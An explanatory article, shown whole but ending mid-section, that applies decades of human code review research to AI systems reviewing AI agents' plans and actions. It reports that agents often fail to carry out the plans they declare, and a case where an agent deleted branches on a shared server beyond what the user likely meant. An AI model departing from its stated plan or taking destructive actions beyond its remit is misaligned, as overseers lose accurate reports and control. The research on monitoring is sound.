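# What code review research predicts about AI systems that review AI plans and actions

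## Code review, plan review and how a catch rate is measured

In code review, people other than the author read program code to look for mistakes, usually before the code goes into use. Software companies have relied on it since the 1970s, and for almost as long researchers have measured how many of the faults reviewers find and what raises or lowers that number. AI systems now write code and also review the code, plans and commands of other AI systems, often with no person reading along. The research on human reviewers is an obvious source of predictions about AI reviewers, though its findings may not hold for language models.

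### Code changes, pull requests and agents

Programmers mostly alter existing programs. A code change is the set of edits that belong to one piece of work, which may be a dozen lines in one file or a thousand lines across thirty files. Review tools display it as a diff, which lists the lines the author removed and added. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the author keeps the change on a branch, a separate line of work within the same project, and then opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Colleagues can comment on particular lines and, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*, see the results of automated tests and builds next to the change.

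*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. The paper excludes programs that only complete the line a programmer is typing. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, combines a language model with software that lets it search a project, edit many files and run commands. An AI reviewer is a language model, with or without tools, that comments on, approves or rejects someone else's work.

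### From formal inspection to modern code review

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure at IBM that researchers now call formal inspection. A moderator leads a team of about four people, who take the parts of designer, coder and tester. Each member studies the material alone, and then the team meets for at most two hours. A reader goes through the work piece by piece, and the moderator notes every error without letting the group discuss repairs. Afterwards the author fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. IBM's teams inspected designs written in ordinary English as well as code, so there is a precedent for reviewing an AI agent's plan.

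*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts that the procedure was rigid and that researchers were looking for lighter alternatives by the early 1990s. Most teams today use what is called modern code review. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) describes the usual process: an author submits a change through an online tool, other developers inspect the change rather than the whole program, and the author uploads new versions until the reviewers are satisfied or reject the change. The process has no fixed roles and doesn't require a meeting.

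Modern code review is harder to measure than inspection. Inspection teams recorded their hours and the errors they found. A modern review leaves comments and an approval, and the approval looks the same in the tool whether the reviewer read carefully for an hour or rubber-stamped the change (approved it without examining it) in ten seconds.

### Plan review and action review

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project without changing it and then writes out which files it intends to change and how. It starts work only after someone has accepted the plan. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, treat reviewing the plan as a separate review task. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source projects. Of these, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on files and locations, and 40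 on testing. One project supplied 66 of the 85 files, so these counts are only a rough guide to what plans contain. The reviewer of a plan may itself be a model. *Adversarial Review* (2026) has AI reviewers check the plan first and the finished code later, and under its instructions, the two reviews must not be merged.

Suppose a company's storage is nearly full, and someone asks an agent to delete old files that nobody uses any more. The agent writes a twelve-step plan. Step 3 lists the old files, which the agent defines as those nobody has modified for a year. Steps 4 to 8 deal with disk space, folder permissions and nightly jobs that have to pause. Step 9 deletes every file on the list. Steps 10 to 12 restart the jobs and report how much space is free.

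The definition in step 3 is wrong. A template that the billing program opens every morning may have gone unmodified for three years, in which case step 3 lists it and step 9 removes it. Neither step looks alarming alone, since step 3 only makes a list and step 9 does what the user asked. This is a delocalised fault. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, use the term for a defect that a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge about several parts of the code.

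A test might have exposed a comparable slip in the agent's code, but nobody can compile or test a sentence in a plan. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) makes this point about instruction files, the prose instructions that agents read before they work on a project. Compilers, type-checkers and test suites do not apply to such text, so only review can catch its errors. Plans are similar, except that a plan usually leads to code that someone can test afterwards, which helps little if the plan leads to a deletion. Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues built, attaches a command or test to each phase to show whether it succeeded, but these checks run only once the work has begun.

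Plans also rest on unstated premises. One of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed recalled a plan that a network constraint made impossible. Another team had recorded the constraint deep in its own wiki, so a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed it.

An agent also may not do what its plan lays out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three models their own plans as text, without software to enforce them, and checked whether the agents carried out every step in order. On a benchmark of real software bugs, they did so in 12% to 25% of runs, depending on the model, and in under 4% of runs whose plans had more than ten steps. Few plans were that long, none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and an agent can depart from its plan and still fix the bug. Even so, the result casts doubt on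 a habit of several of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who took the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and read it instead of the code.

In action review, the reviewer judges a single command or step just before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system, in which a model replaces the person who would otherwise click "approve". The main difference from code review is that a mistake may be impossible to undo. A team that merges a bad edit can usually restore the earlier version, but a deleted file with no backup can't be recovered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm on a ten-point scale, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

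Anthropic reports a real case similar to the file-deletion plan. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An action reviewer at step 9 of the twelve-step plan faces a similar problem. The command is "delete every file on the list", and whether that is safe depends on a definition in step 3.

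### Catch rate, efficiency, false alarms and approvals

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A reviewer stops 8 of the harmful actions and 20 harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of faults that the reviewer finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer objects to, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. The approval rate is the share of all items that the reviewer lets through, here 972 of 1,000, or 97.2%. Of the reviewer's 28 objections, 8 are right, or just under 29%.

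Efficiency is the number of faults found per hour of reviewing. If the reviewer took four hours to stop 8 of the 10 harmful actions, the efficiency was two per hour. A colleague who reviews the same 1,000 actions in one hour and stops only 5 of the harmful ones has an efficiency of five per hour but a catch rate of 50%. The two measures can move in opposite directions, and they are easy to confuse because the literature uses several names for the catch rate. Baum and colleagues call it "effectiveness", machine-learning papers call it "recall", and Fagan called it "error detection efficiency". Some authors instead report the false-negative rate, the share of faults missed, which is 20% for the first reviewer.

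An approval rate alone is almost useless for estimating a catch rate. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who stops 28 harmless actions and no harmful ones approves 97.2%, and so does a reviewer who stops all 10 harmful actions and 18 harmless ones. Anthropic has published both rates for people who use Claude Code. Users approved 97% of the requests to run an action, which would be unremarkable if nearly all the requests were safe. But in a separate experiment, Anthropic reports, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

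The share of objections that are right depends on how common harmful actions are. If the reviewer is as good as before but only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, it will still raise about 20 false alarms but only 0.8 true ones on average, so roughly one objection in 26 will be right. A reviewer that did well in a test full of harmful actions can therefore be a nuisance in ordinary use, even though it has not become any worse.

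Counting is less straightforward with code because one change can contain several faults, and there is no fixed number of places where a reviewer might wrongly object. Many studies of code review therefore leave out the false alarm rate and report the share of comments that were correct or useful.

### How researchers learn what a reviewer missed

A catch rate is the share of existing faults that reviewers find, so calculating it requires knowing how many faults there were. In ordinary work, nobody knows that number. Researchers have three ways to address this.

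Experimenters can plant defects themselves, so that they know which of those defects each reviewer missed. Baum and colleagues added defects to changes from an open-source program and had 50 participants, most of them professional developers, review the result. Planted defects may not resemble the ones programmers introduce by accident, in kind or in number. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a language model planted 150 defects in 30 pieces of work, an average of five each, which is far more than a reviewer would expect in most finished work. The work may also contain defects that nobody planted. When a reviewer in that experiment correctly reported one of these, the scoring counted the report as a false alarm.

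Another way is to wait for the faults to surface. Fagan compared the errors that inspections found with those that turned up in later testing and use. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) start with a bug that a project has already fixed, use the version-control command "git blame" to find the pull request that last touched the faulty lines, and ask AI reviewers to review that pull request as if it were new. These faults are real, which is a considerable advantage. But faults that nobody has noticed yet are not counted, so a catch rate like Fagan's is too high whenever some errors stay hidden.

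Working backwards from a bug to the change that introduced it can mislead, because the last person to touch a line may only have reformatted it. Pereira and colleagues kept 584 of 2,294 cases after dropping every bug that a model judged impossible to detect from the code or that did not lead back to exactly one pull request. The second filter probably removes many faults that arise from a combination of changes. Each remaining case has one known defect, and a reviewer gets no credit for reporting a different, equally real one. The collection also biases comparisons with human reviewers. Every fault in it got past whatever review the project carried out at the time, so the human reviewers of those pull requests would score zero by construction.

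The remaining way to measure a catch rate is to compare a reviewer with other reviewers. Yang and colleagues collected 1,962 concerns from reviews of instruction files, checked them by hand, and found that three AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. These are shares of what earlier reviewers wrote down, not of the faults present, because people overlook faults and also comment on matters of taste or ask whether a change is needed. An AI reviewer would get no credit for finding a serious fault that everyone else had missed. *AACR-Bench* (2026) partly remedies this by adding comments from models to the human ones and having experts verify them all, which yields 1,505 comments on 200 pull requests. It still omits any fault that neither people nor models noticed.

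### Human factors and their counterparts in models

Research on human reviewers has concentrated on a handful of influences, and each has a rough counterpart in an AI reviewer.

For a person, review size is the number of lines or files to read in one review. One practitioner in the *Waypoint* interviews would read at most one page of a plan before accepting it. For a model, the equivalent is the length of the text it receives, including the change or plan and any surrounding material. In the deletion plan, five steps separate the wrong definition from its consequence, and a longer plan could separate them by fifty.

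A reviewer's expertise consists of general skill and familiarity with the project. For an AI reviewer, general skill corresponds to the model's ability, which an organisation can improve by switching to a stronger model. Familiarity corresponds to how much of the project's other files, documentation and history the model can see. In *AACR-Bench*, half of the comments (754) required only the changed passage, 518 required the whole file, and 233 required knowledge from elsewhere in the project. Reviewing the billing template also requires knowledge from elsewhere, because the reviewer has to know that a program reads the template every day.

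For AI reviewers, the nearest equivalent to time pressure is a limit on how much a model reasons before it answers. Model developers offer settings that control this, and *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) compares reviews by the same models at different settings. More reasoning costs more money, as does an extra hour of an engineer's time.

Approval norms are the habits and expectations that determine how readily people approve work. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Norms also differ between tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, though rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a different approach. The counterpart in a model is its threshold for objecting, which is how likely and how serious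 a problem must seem before the model blocks something. Developers can change this threshold with one sentence of instruction. Anthropic tells the first stage of its action reviewer to err on the side of blocking, which catches more dangerous actions but also stops more harmless ones.

Both people and models can notice a fault without objecting to it. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Anthropic's Haiku, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 faulty code changes and had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. An AI reviewer of the deletion plan might likewise note that some unmodified files could still be in use, yet approve all twelve steps.

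## Records and field trials of formal inspections

The oldest measurements of what reviewers find come from formal inspections, because the companies that held them recorded who attended, how long they read and what they found. Two rules that programmers still hear came from these inspections. One is to read no more than about 200 lines an hour, and the other is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The evidence for reading slowly is fairly good, but the evidence for limiting the size of a review is much weaker. A randomised trial at the telephone-equipment maker Lucent and its follow-up suggest that who reviews the code matters more than how the company organises the inspection.

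### Fagan's procedure and results

IBM inspected software at three points: when the design was nearly as detailed as code, when the code first compiled without errors, and after the programmer had tested it. Each inspection had five steps, and Fagan gave each step its own purpose because he thought a team worked best with one objective at a time.

An inspection began with an overview that introduced the team to the design, though code inspections could skip it. In preparation, members also studied a ranking of the error types that recent inspections had found and a checklist of clues to them. One item on the code checklist was whether the program tested the correct condition. Fagan expected members to understand the design or code by the end of preparation but to find only a few errors. He expected the team to find most errors in the meeting, where the reader had to cover every branch of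 the logic at least once and the moderator recorded the type and severity of each error. Finally, the author made repairs and the moderator checked them. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the whole team inspected it again.

Fagan's main test was part of an operating system that three programmers designed and 13 coded. Inspections raised coding productivity by 23%, even after counting the hours they took. People may work harder when they know someone is studying them, so Fagan also examined a later sample of routine work and found nearly the same gain. Per thousand lines, the design inspection saved 94 programmer hours and the code inspection saved 51, but the inspection after testing took 20 hours more than it saved. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in a walk-through, a less formal meeting that the code's author leads.

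Fagan also reported catch rates. In one systems-programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors discovered during development. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8, and six months of use turned up none, which gives a catch rate of 82%. These numbers are encouraging, but Fagan was reporting on his own method, with few projects and no random assignment, and he warned that the results might not hold elsewhere.

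### Where the speed and size rules come from

For systems code, Fagan listed speeds of 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At those speeds, a team of four spends about 59 person-hours on a thousand lines before anyone repairs an error. He offered the figures as a cautious basis for a first schedule, until a project had its own records to use instead. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) likewise called for each site to fit the time estimates to its own conditions. Fagan had not compared slow readers with fast ones to set these speeds. Aetna's team worked several times faster, preparing at 709 lines of code an hour and inspecting at 539, and had the highest catch rate he reported.

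Fagan had seen that most teams found fewer errors after two hours. At 150 lines an hour, a team gets through 300 lines in that time, so the size limit is 300 lines per session. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports that Lucent's developers generally kept to this limit in the 1990s.

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) describes 203 inspections held between 1987 and 1990 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs uncrewed space missions for NASA. Finding a fault took 1.1 staff hours on average and fixing it took half an hour, whereas recent projects at the laboratory had needed 5 to 17 hours to fix each fault found in formal testing. The more pages an inspection covered, the fewer faults it found per page. However, only 34 of the inspections were of code. The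 others covered requirements, designs and test documents, and requirements had far more faults per page than code did, so pooling them all in one chart may mix the effect of a document's length with that of its type. The laboratory also limited meetings to two hours, so teams with more pages had to go faster, and the chart can't separate the effect of size from that of speed.

The figure of 200 to 400 lines comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. In 2006 it finished a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems, where 50 developers had used its product for ten months to review every change to a conferencing program. These were online reviews, not formal inspections. In an article for CM Crossroads, SmartBear plotted faults found per thousand lines against review size. It saw a steep drop above 200 lines, and recommended 200 as a good limit and 400 as the absolute maximum.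 From a similar chart for reading speed, it advised against going faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear reasoned that someone who reads at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour, should not review for more than an hour at a time. It added that other studies supported the one-hour limit.

### Why faults per line fall with size

Both the laboratory and SmartBear divided the number of faults by the amount of material, then compared that rate with the amount of material. The rate can fall as changes get longer even if reviewers do equally well on long and short changes. For example, a reviewer who finds 3 faults in every change would find 30 faults per thousand lines in a 100-line change and 5 per thousand in a 600-line change.

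| Lines reviewed | Faults found | Found per thousand lines | Catch rate if code has 40 faults per thousand lines | Catch rate if every change has 4 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| 200 | 3 | 15 | 38% | 75% |
| 600 | 3 | 5 | 13% | 75% |

If programmers make 40 faults in every thousand lines, the reviewer's catch rate falls steeply as changes get longer, and long reviews are a problem. But if every change has 4 faults, perhaps because long changes mostly move or rename existing code, the catch rate stays at 75%. The curve looks the same in both cases, and only someone who knows how many faults were present can tell which is true. The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines each (3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews), so some must have been very large.

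The curve also doesn't show where a limit should be. Three divided by the number of lines drops steeply at first and then flattens out, even if the reviewer never becomes overloaded. A steep drop around 200 lines is therefore not evidence that reviewers start to fail there.

The chart of reading speed has the same flaw, because it too has lines of code on both axes. A reviewer who finds 15 faults an hour finds 100 per thousand lines when reading 150 lines an hour, and 30 per thousand when reading 500. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* points out a result in SmartBear's full study that fits this account. In 94% of reviews, people found fewer than 20 faults an hour regardless of the review's size, and SmartBear concluded that the hourly rate was constant. That overstates the result, since rates under 20 an hour can still differ a great deal, and 61% of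 a sample of 300 reviews found no faults. But if the hourly rate is steady, dividing a 600-line change into six pieces will help only if the reviewer spends more time on it in total.

About 15% of the Cisco reviews included the author's notes explaining the change, and reviewers found hardly any faults in those changes. SmartBear considered whether authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or whether the notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After reading a sample of these reviews, SmartBear favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. Conley thought it more likely that the notes had swayed the reviewers, and wanted to know how often reviewers found faults in the annotated lines, which SmartBear did not report. The same question arises for AI reviewers, because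 coding agents usually submit their work with an explanation.

### Studies that avoid the problem

Researchers can avoid dividing by size by analysing the number of faults found. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) did this in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, using 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at a Lucent site in Nuremberg. They warned that earlier work by Christenson and colleagues had used size on both sides of its equation.

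Half of Nuremberg's code reviews covered more than 1,450 lines, several times SmartBear's maximum. The time reviewers spent preparing was the best predictor of how many faults they found. Among code reviews of the same size, one standard deviation more preparation was associated with 0.56 standard deviations more faults found, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. With preparation held constant, the figure for size was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Reviewers found fewer additional faults with each extra hour of preparation.

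This suggests that managers should worry more about time than about size, but finding more faults may also make a review longer, because the reviewer has to understand each problem and write it down. The number of faults found also doesn't show how many remained.

The best evidence on reading speed comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009), which estimated the share of faults that reviews caught. It used two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which developers log their own time and mistakes and review their own designs and code. The records allow this estimate because later steps such as testing expose many of the faults that a review missed. Reading speed affected the share of faults caught even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developers' ability. Without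 that adjustment, slow reading might have looked effective only because careful developers both read slowly and find more faults.

At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, design reviews found nearly two thirds of the faults and code reviews found more than half. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a study of records from the same training programme, reports a somewhat lower rate for design reviews, which caught 53% of the faults that developers introduced during design.

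These results support slow reading, but they do not show that reviews suddenly fail above 200 lines an hour. They also come from people checking their own work. A colleague may need longer to understand the code, but may also notice mistakes that its author overlooks. If time per line matters, the nearest equivalent for an AI reviewer is how much it reasons about each line or plan step, rather than how much text it receives.

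### The randomised trial at Lucent

Company records can't show whether a different procedure would have found more faults, because teams may choose their procedure to suit the code. Porter and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a live project at Lucent. Six developers were building a compiler for the company's telephone switches, with more than 55,000 new lines of C++. They and five colleagues from other projects served as reviewers. For 18 months, whenever a piece of code was ready for inspection, a researcher randomly chose the reviewers and the procedure.

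The trial randomly assigned each piece of code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, chance also determined whether the second team waited for the author to repair the faults the first team had found. Two teams of four would have cost too much, so the trial left them out. The pieces of code averaged about 300 lines.

The 88 inspections found a median of 12 faults per thousand lines. Teams of four found no more than teams of two, although they used significantly more working hours. Two teams found no more than one team with the same total number of reviewers. Inspections by a single reviewer found fewer faults, and the project dropped that arrangement after seven of them. The project also stopped requiring that the faults one team found be repaired before the next team inspected the code, because with two teams of two this raised the median wait between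 request and final meeting from about 10 working days to 20. Overall, Porter and colleagues found that the arrangement had no significant effect on faults found per thousand lines. That measure is less of a problem here than in the Cisco study, because team size was assigned at random, regardless of code length.

Four reviewers did no better than two, which is puzzling because members of the larger teams found as many faults in preparation as members of the smaller ones, and reviewers of the same code rarely reported the same fault. Four people should have found about twice as many faults as two. Porter and colleagues suspected that larger teams wrongly dismissed real faults in the meeting, since they rejected more of their members' suspicions there. Chance may also have played a part, because only 13 inspections had four reviewers and the number of faults varied widely between pieces of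 code. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that a third and fourth reviewer add nothing.

The lack of overlap also suggests that reviewers missed many faults, since two people who each find most of the faults in a piece of code must find some of the same ones. Much of what they reported was minor. Of the issues recorded at meetings, 18% were faults in the program's behavior or efficiency, 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% needed no change.

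### Reviewers, authors and code

The results varied so much within each arrangement that the researchers reanalysed the same 88 inspections to find out why. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) modelled the number of faults found rather than the number per line, which also avoids the problem with size. About half of the variation depended on the length of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two reviewers, B and F, was on the team. The number of reviewers, the number of teams and the repairs between teams made no significant difference. The lecture slides *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010) attribute about 50% of the variation to the code and reviewers and about 2% to the arrangement.

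Reviewers found more faults in longer pieces of code, with a correlation of 0.40. Based on the figures that Porter and colleagues published, length accounted for about 16% of the variation in faults found, and the presence of reviewers B and F for about 18%. All 11 regular reviewers had been with the company for at least five years, had similar backgrounds and had been trained in inspections, so a manager might well have considered them interchangeable.

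The researchers could not isolate the effect of who wrote the code. One of the six authors wrote 35 of the 88 pieces, including 17 of the 19 that belonged to the compiler's symbol table, where reviewers found the fewest faults. The low count could reflect a careful author or an easy component. Reviewers also found more faults in the first three months, when the team was writing different components, so the effects of timing and component are hard to separate. The statistical procedure had selected the project's phase as a predictor, but the researchers replaced it with the component because that was easier to interpret.

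The finding about reviewers also calls for some caution, because the analysis picked two people out of 11 and then estimated their influence from the same data, which tends to exaggerate it. Reviewer F also never did an inspection with a single reviewer and a single team, which may partly explain why that arrangement did badly. Still, the evidence for differences between reviewers is stronger than that for any of the arrangements. For AI reviewers, the comparable choice is which model does the reviewing.

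### What meetings add

Fagan built his procedure around the meeting because he expected a team to find most of the errors together. Researchers later checked this by counting the faults first found at the meeting, after each member had searched alone. Votta found that such faults made up only about 5% of the total in 50 industrial design inspections, as Porter and colleagues recount, while Humphrey had put the average at about 25%. In the Lucent trial it was 30%. Votta and his colleagues on that trial suggested that the type of inspection might explain the difference. Design inspections have larger teams, which find more in preparation, and reviewers may prepare more thoroughly because design mistakes do more damage.

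These percentages don't measure how much a meeting helps, because the reviewers might have found the same faults by spending the time reading alone. *A Family of Empirical Studies* describes experiments that tested this with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers, who inspected requirements documents. In some teams, members read the document to become familiar with it and then searched for faults together. In others, members searched alone and then met to pool their results, and in the rest they searched alone twice and never met. The teams that never met found the most faults but also raised the most false alarms. Teams that met were more likely to find 5 of the 42 faults, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. An industrial case study of 3,000 inspections found that those without meetings were just as effective.

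Teams can also lose faults in meetings. In an earlier experiment with graduate students, Porter and colleagues found that meetings added about as little as Votta had reported, and that the teams offset this gain by failing to report faults members had found on their own. Meetings also filter out false alarms, which saves the author work. In meetings at Lucent, teams dismissed an average of 26% of the issues a reviewer had raised in preparation, but the researchers did not know how many of those were genuine faults.

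## Controlled experiments with planted faults

Experimenters who plant faults can count the faults that reviewers miss and change one condition at a time. Their results support keeping reviews small more firmly than the records from Cisco and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory do, although nobody has shown why size matters. Giving reviewers a specific task while they read also seems to help. Reviewers' years of experience predict little about how well they find faults, and the main experiment on time pressure applied too little of it to show much about its effect.

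These experiments are artificial in similar ways. Participants usually read unfamiliar material, can't question its author and know that they should be looking for faults. They also see far more faults than usual. One change in the experiment by Baum and colleagues had three faults in 31 lines, and a participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". The catch rates are therefore a poor guide to how many faults reviewers catch in ordinary work. Differences between conditions are more trustworthy, because everyone in an experiment works in the same artificial setting.

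### Small and large changes

Baum and colleagues asked each of 50 participants to review one small change and two large ones from jEdit, a text editor for programmers. Participants saw the old and new code side by side in a web browser and had no time limit. On average, they found 59% of the faults in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

| Change | Lines shown | Faults | Average time | Lines per hour | Catch rate |
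|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 8 minutes | 220 | 59% |
| Large, mostly moved code | 490 | 9 | 24 minutes | 1,230 | 35% |
| Large, new search feature | 233 | 10 | 27 minutes | 520 | 35% |

The small change might have contained easier faults, so the researchers compared results for one kind of mistake that appeared in both the small change and the 490-line one, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, a method for moving a column expects the old position and then the new one, but the calling code passes the new one first. Of the 50 participants, 38 (76%) noticed. The 490-line change contained two mistakes of this kind, and only 32% to 40% of participants found each one, depending on the mistake and on which large change they reviewed first. Of the 25 participants who reviewed the 490-line change right after the small one, 19 had caught the mistake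 in the small change, and 10 of those 19 missed the first of the two in the large one. None of the 25 missed the mistake in the small change but caught that first one in the large change.

Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could have lowered the later results. Tiredness probably explains little of the difference, because participants found about as many of the swapped values when the 490-line change came last as when it came second. Dropout is a bigger concern, because 92 people submitted the small review and only 50 finished all three. Those who dropped out had done worse on the small change, on average, and might have lowered the catch rate for the large changes further if they had stayed.

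The experiment supports keeping reviews small, but not setting a limit at a particular number of lines, because line count only roughly measures how much a reviewer has to understand. One of the two large changes had twice as many lines as the other, yet participants caught the same share of faults in both. The longer one mostly moved existing code, while the shorter one altered a complicated algorithm.

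Participants also read the large changes much faster. They read the small change at about 220 lines an hour, close to the speed suggested by records of developers' own reviews, and the 490-line change more than five times as fast. Size and reading speed therefore varied together. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether a large change overwhelms reviewers or whether they are unwilling to spend fifteen times as long on it as on a small one. Time was the best predictor of how many faults a participant found in total, with about one more fault for every 15 extra minutes. If lack of time is the whole explanation, someone who read a large change slowly enough would do as well as on a small one. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't require participants to read at a fixed speed.

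### Working memory

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Its limits could explain why large changes are hard to review, since a reviewer has to relate each part to what came before. Baum and colleagues measured it by showing people a series of letters, having them solve a small arithmetic problem after each one, and then asking them to recall the letters. Of the 50 participants, 45 took this test.

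Their scores had almost no correlation with how many faults they found overall: Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.05. For delocalised faults alone, tau was a statistically significant 0.24, and for all other faults it was −0.01.

Finding delocalised faults plausibly depends on memory. To notice the swapped values, a reader has to remember which order the method expects while looking at the call, or the other way round. In contrast, a reader could spot the small change's two off-by-one boundary checks by looking at a few adjacent lines. Still, some people with high memory scores found few delocalised faults. The evidence is also limited, because only 6 of the 22 faults were delocalised and a correlation of 0.24 is weak.

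If working memory explained why people do worse on large changes, the performance of people with low working memory scores should have dropped more on those changes than that of people with high scores. Baum and colleagues looked for such a difference and found nothing close to significant. The test was not very sensitive, because half the participants scored at least 45 out of 50, which left little room to distinguish good memories from excellent ones. Working memory is a reasonable explanation of why people miss delocalised faults, but it has not been shown to explain the effect of size. It is also a weak basis for predictions about a language model, which receives the whole change at once, so the effect of long inputs on models needs its own experiments.

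### The order of files

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's position matters in an experiment with 106 participants. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that the participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last, and that they spent significantly less time on later files.

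The original paper, *First Come First Served* (2022), makes a narrower claim. Fregnan and colleagues planted two unrelated faults in two files and swapped the positions of the files. Position made no difference for one fault, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of all reviewers find the fault when its file comes first, 64% lower odds mean that about 26% find it when the file comes last. The effect on that fault was thus larger than "64% more likely" suggests.

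If reviewers hurry through whatever comes last, they should also be prone to missing faults in a plan's irreversible steps, because those often come late. In the deletion plan, the deletion comes after eight other steps.

Baum and colleagues arranged the parts of large code changes either so that related parts were next to each other or so that the reader had to jump between them. Participants found a median of 10.1 faults an hour with the better arrangements and 7.0 with the worse ones, but individual results varied so much that chance could easily have produced this difference (p = 0.26). The researchers had hoped for at least 60 participants and got 50. Of those, 26 thought the badly arranged change was more complicated and 13 thought the opposite. Good order may make a review more pleasant, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps people find more faults.

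Changing the order may also redirect reviewers' attention without increasing it. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which some developers read the tests before the code that the tests check. Those developers found more faults in the tests and the same number in the main code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

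### Splitting a change in two

If small changes are easier to review, splitting a large one might help reviewers. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested this with 28 professional developers and students. They reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The changes gave one enemy a new way of moving and tidied up code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the others received two, one for each purpose. The experimenters had planted three faults.

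Participants with the split version found 17 of a possible 42 faults (40%), and those with the combined version found 20 (48%), a difference well within chance (p = 0.6). Both groups took about 14 minutes on average and understood the purpose of the changes equally well.

This fits the time explanation, since people spent no longer on the split version. The change was also small, and reviewers could realistically find two of its three faults, since only one participant found the third. Splitting a thousand-line change might have a different result, especially if different people reviewed the pieces or the same person reviewed them on different days.

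The split did seem to reduce false alarms, from six to one (p = 0.03). In one false alarm, a participant reading the combined version objected that only one class used a certain method, when several did. Screen recordings suggest that people with the combined version looked less often at the surrounding code before commenting. However, the experimenters tested several outcomes and did not adjust for the greater chance that one would look significant by accident. The result needs repeating, also because there were only seven false alarms in all.

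An earlier study was more favourable to splitting changes. According to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Tao and Kim found in 2015 that students did better on review-related tasks when they received separate changes, and took a similar amount of time. The evidence for splitting is therefore mixed. The case for it is also weaker than the case for small changes, because the pieces of a split change still have to work together, and a fault can lie in how they fit.

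### Time pressure

In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) asked 54 software engineering students to review written requirements and to draft test cases from them. The requirements described a cash machine in one session and an online shop in the other. Most students attended both sessions and worked under time pressure in only one. The two sessions produced 97 observations in total.

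Students earned extra course credit for good work. To create time pressure in some sessions, the researchers multiplied that credit by a number that fell by 0.02 every minute, from 1.8 after five minutes to 1 after 45 minutes and 0.2 after 85 minutes. No student had to stop at a set time.

Students under pressure found 5.9 faults an hour, compared with 4.3 for those without it. The difference was 0.65 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call a medium effect. The students under pressure found slightly fewer faults in total, averaging 4.32 compared with 4.77. If pressure had no effect on the total, a difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time (p = 0.342).

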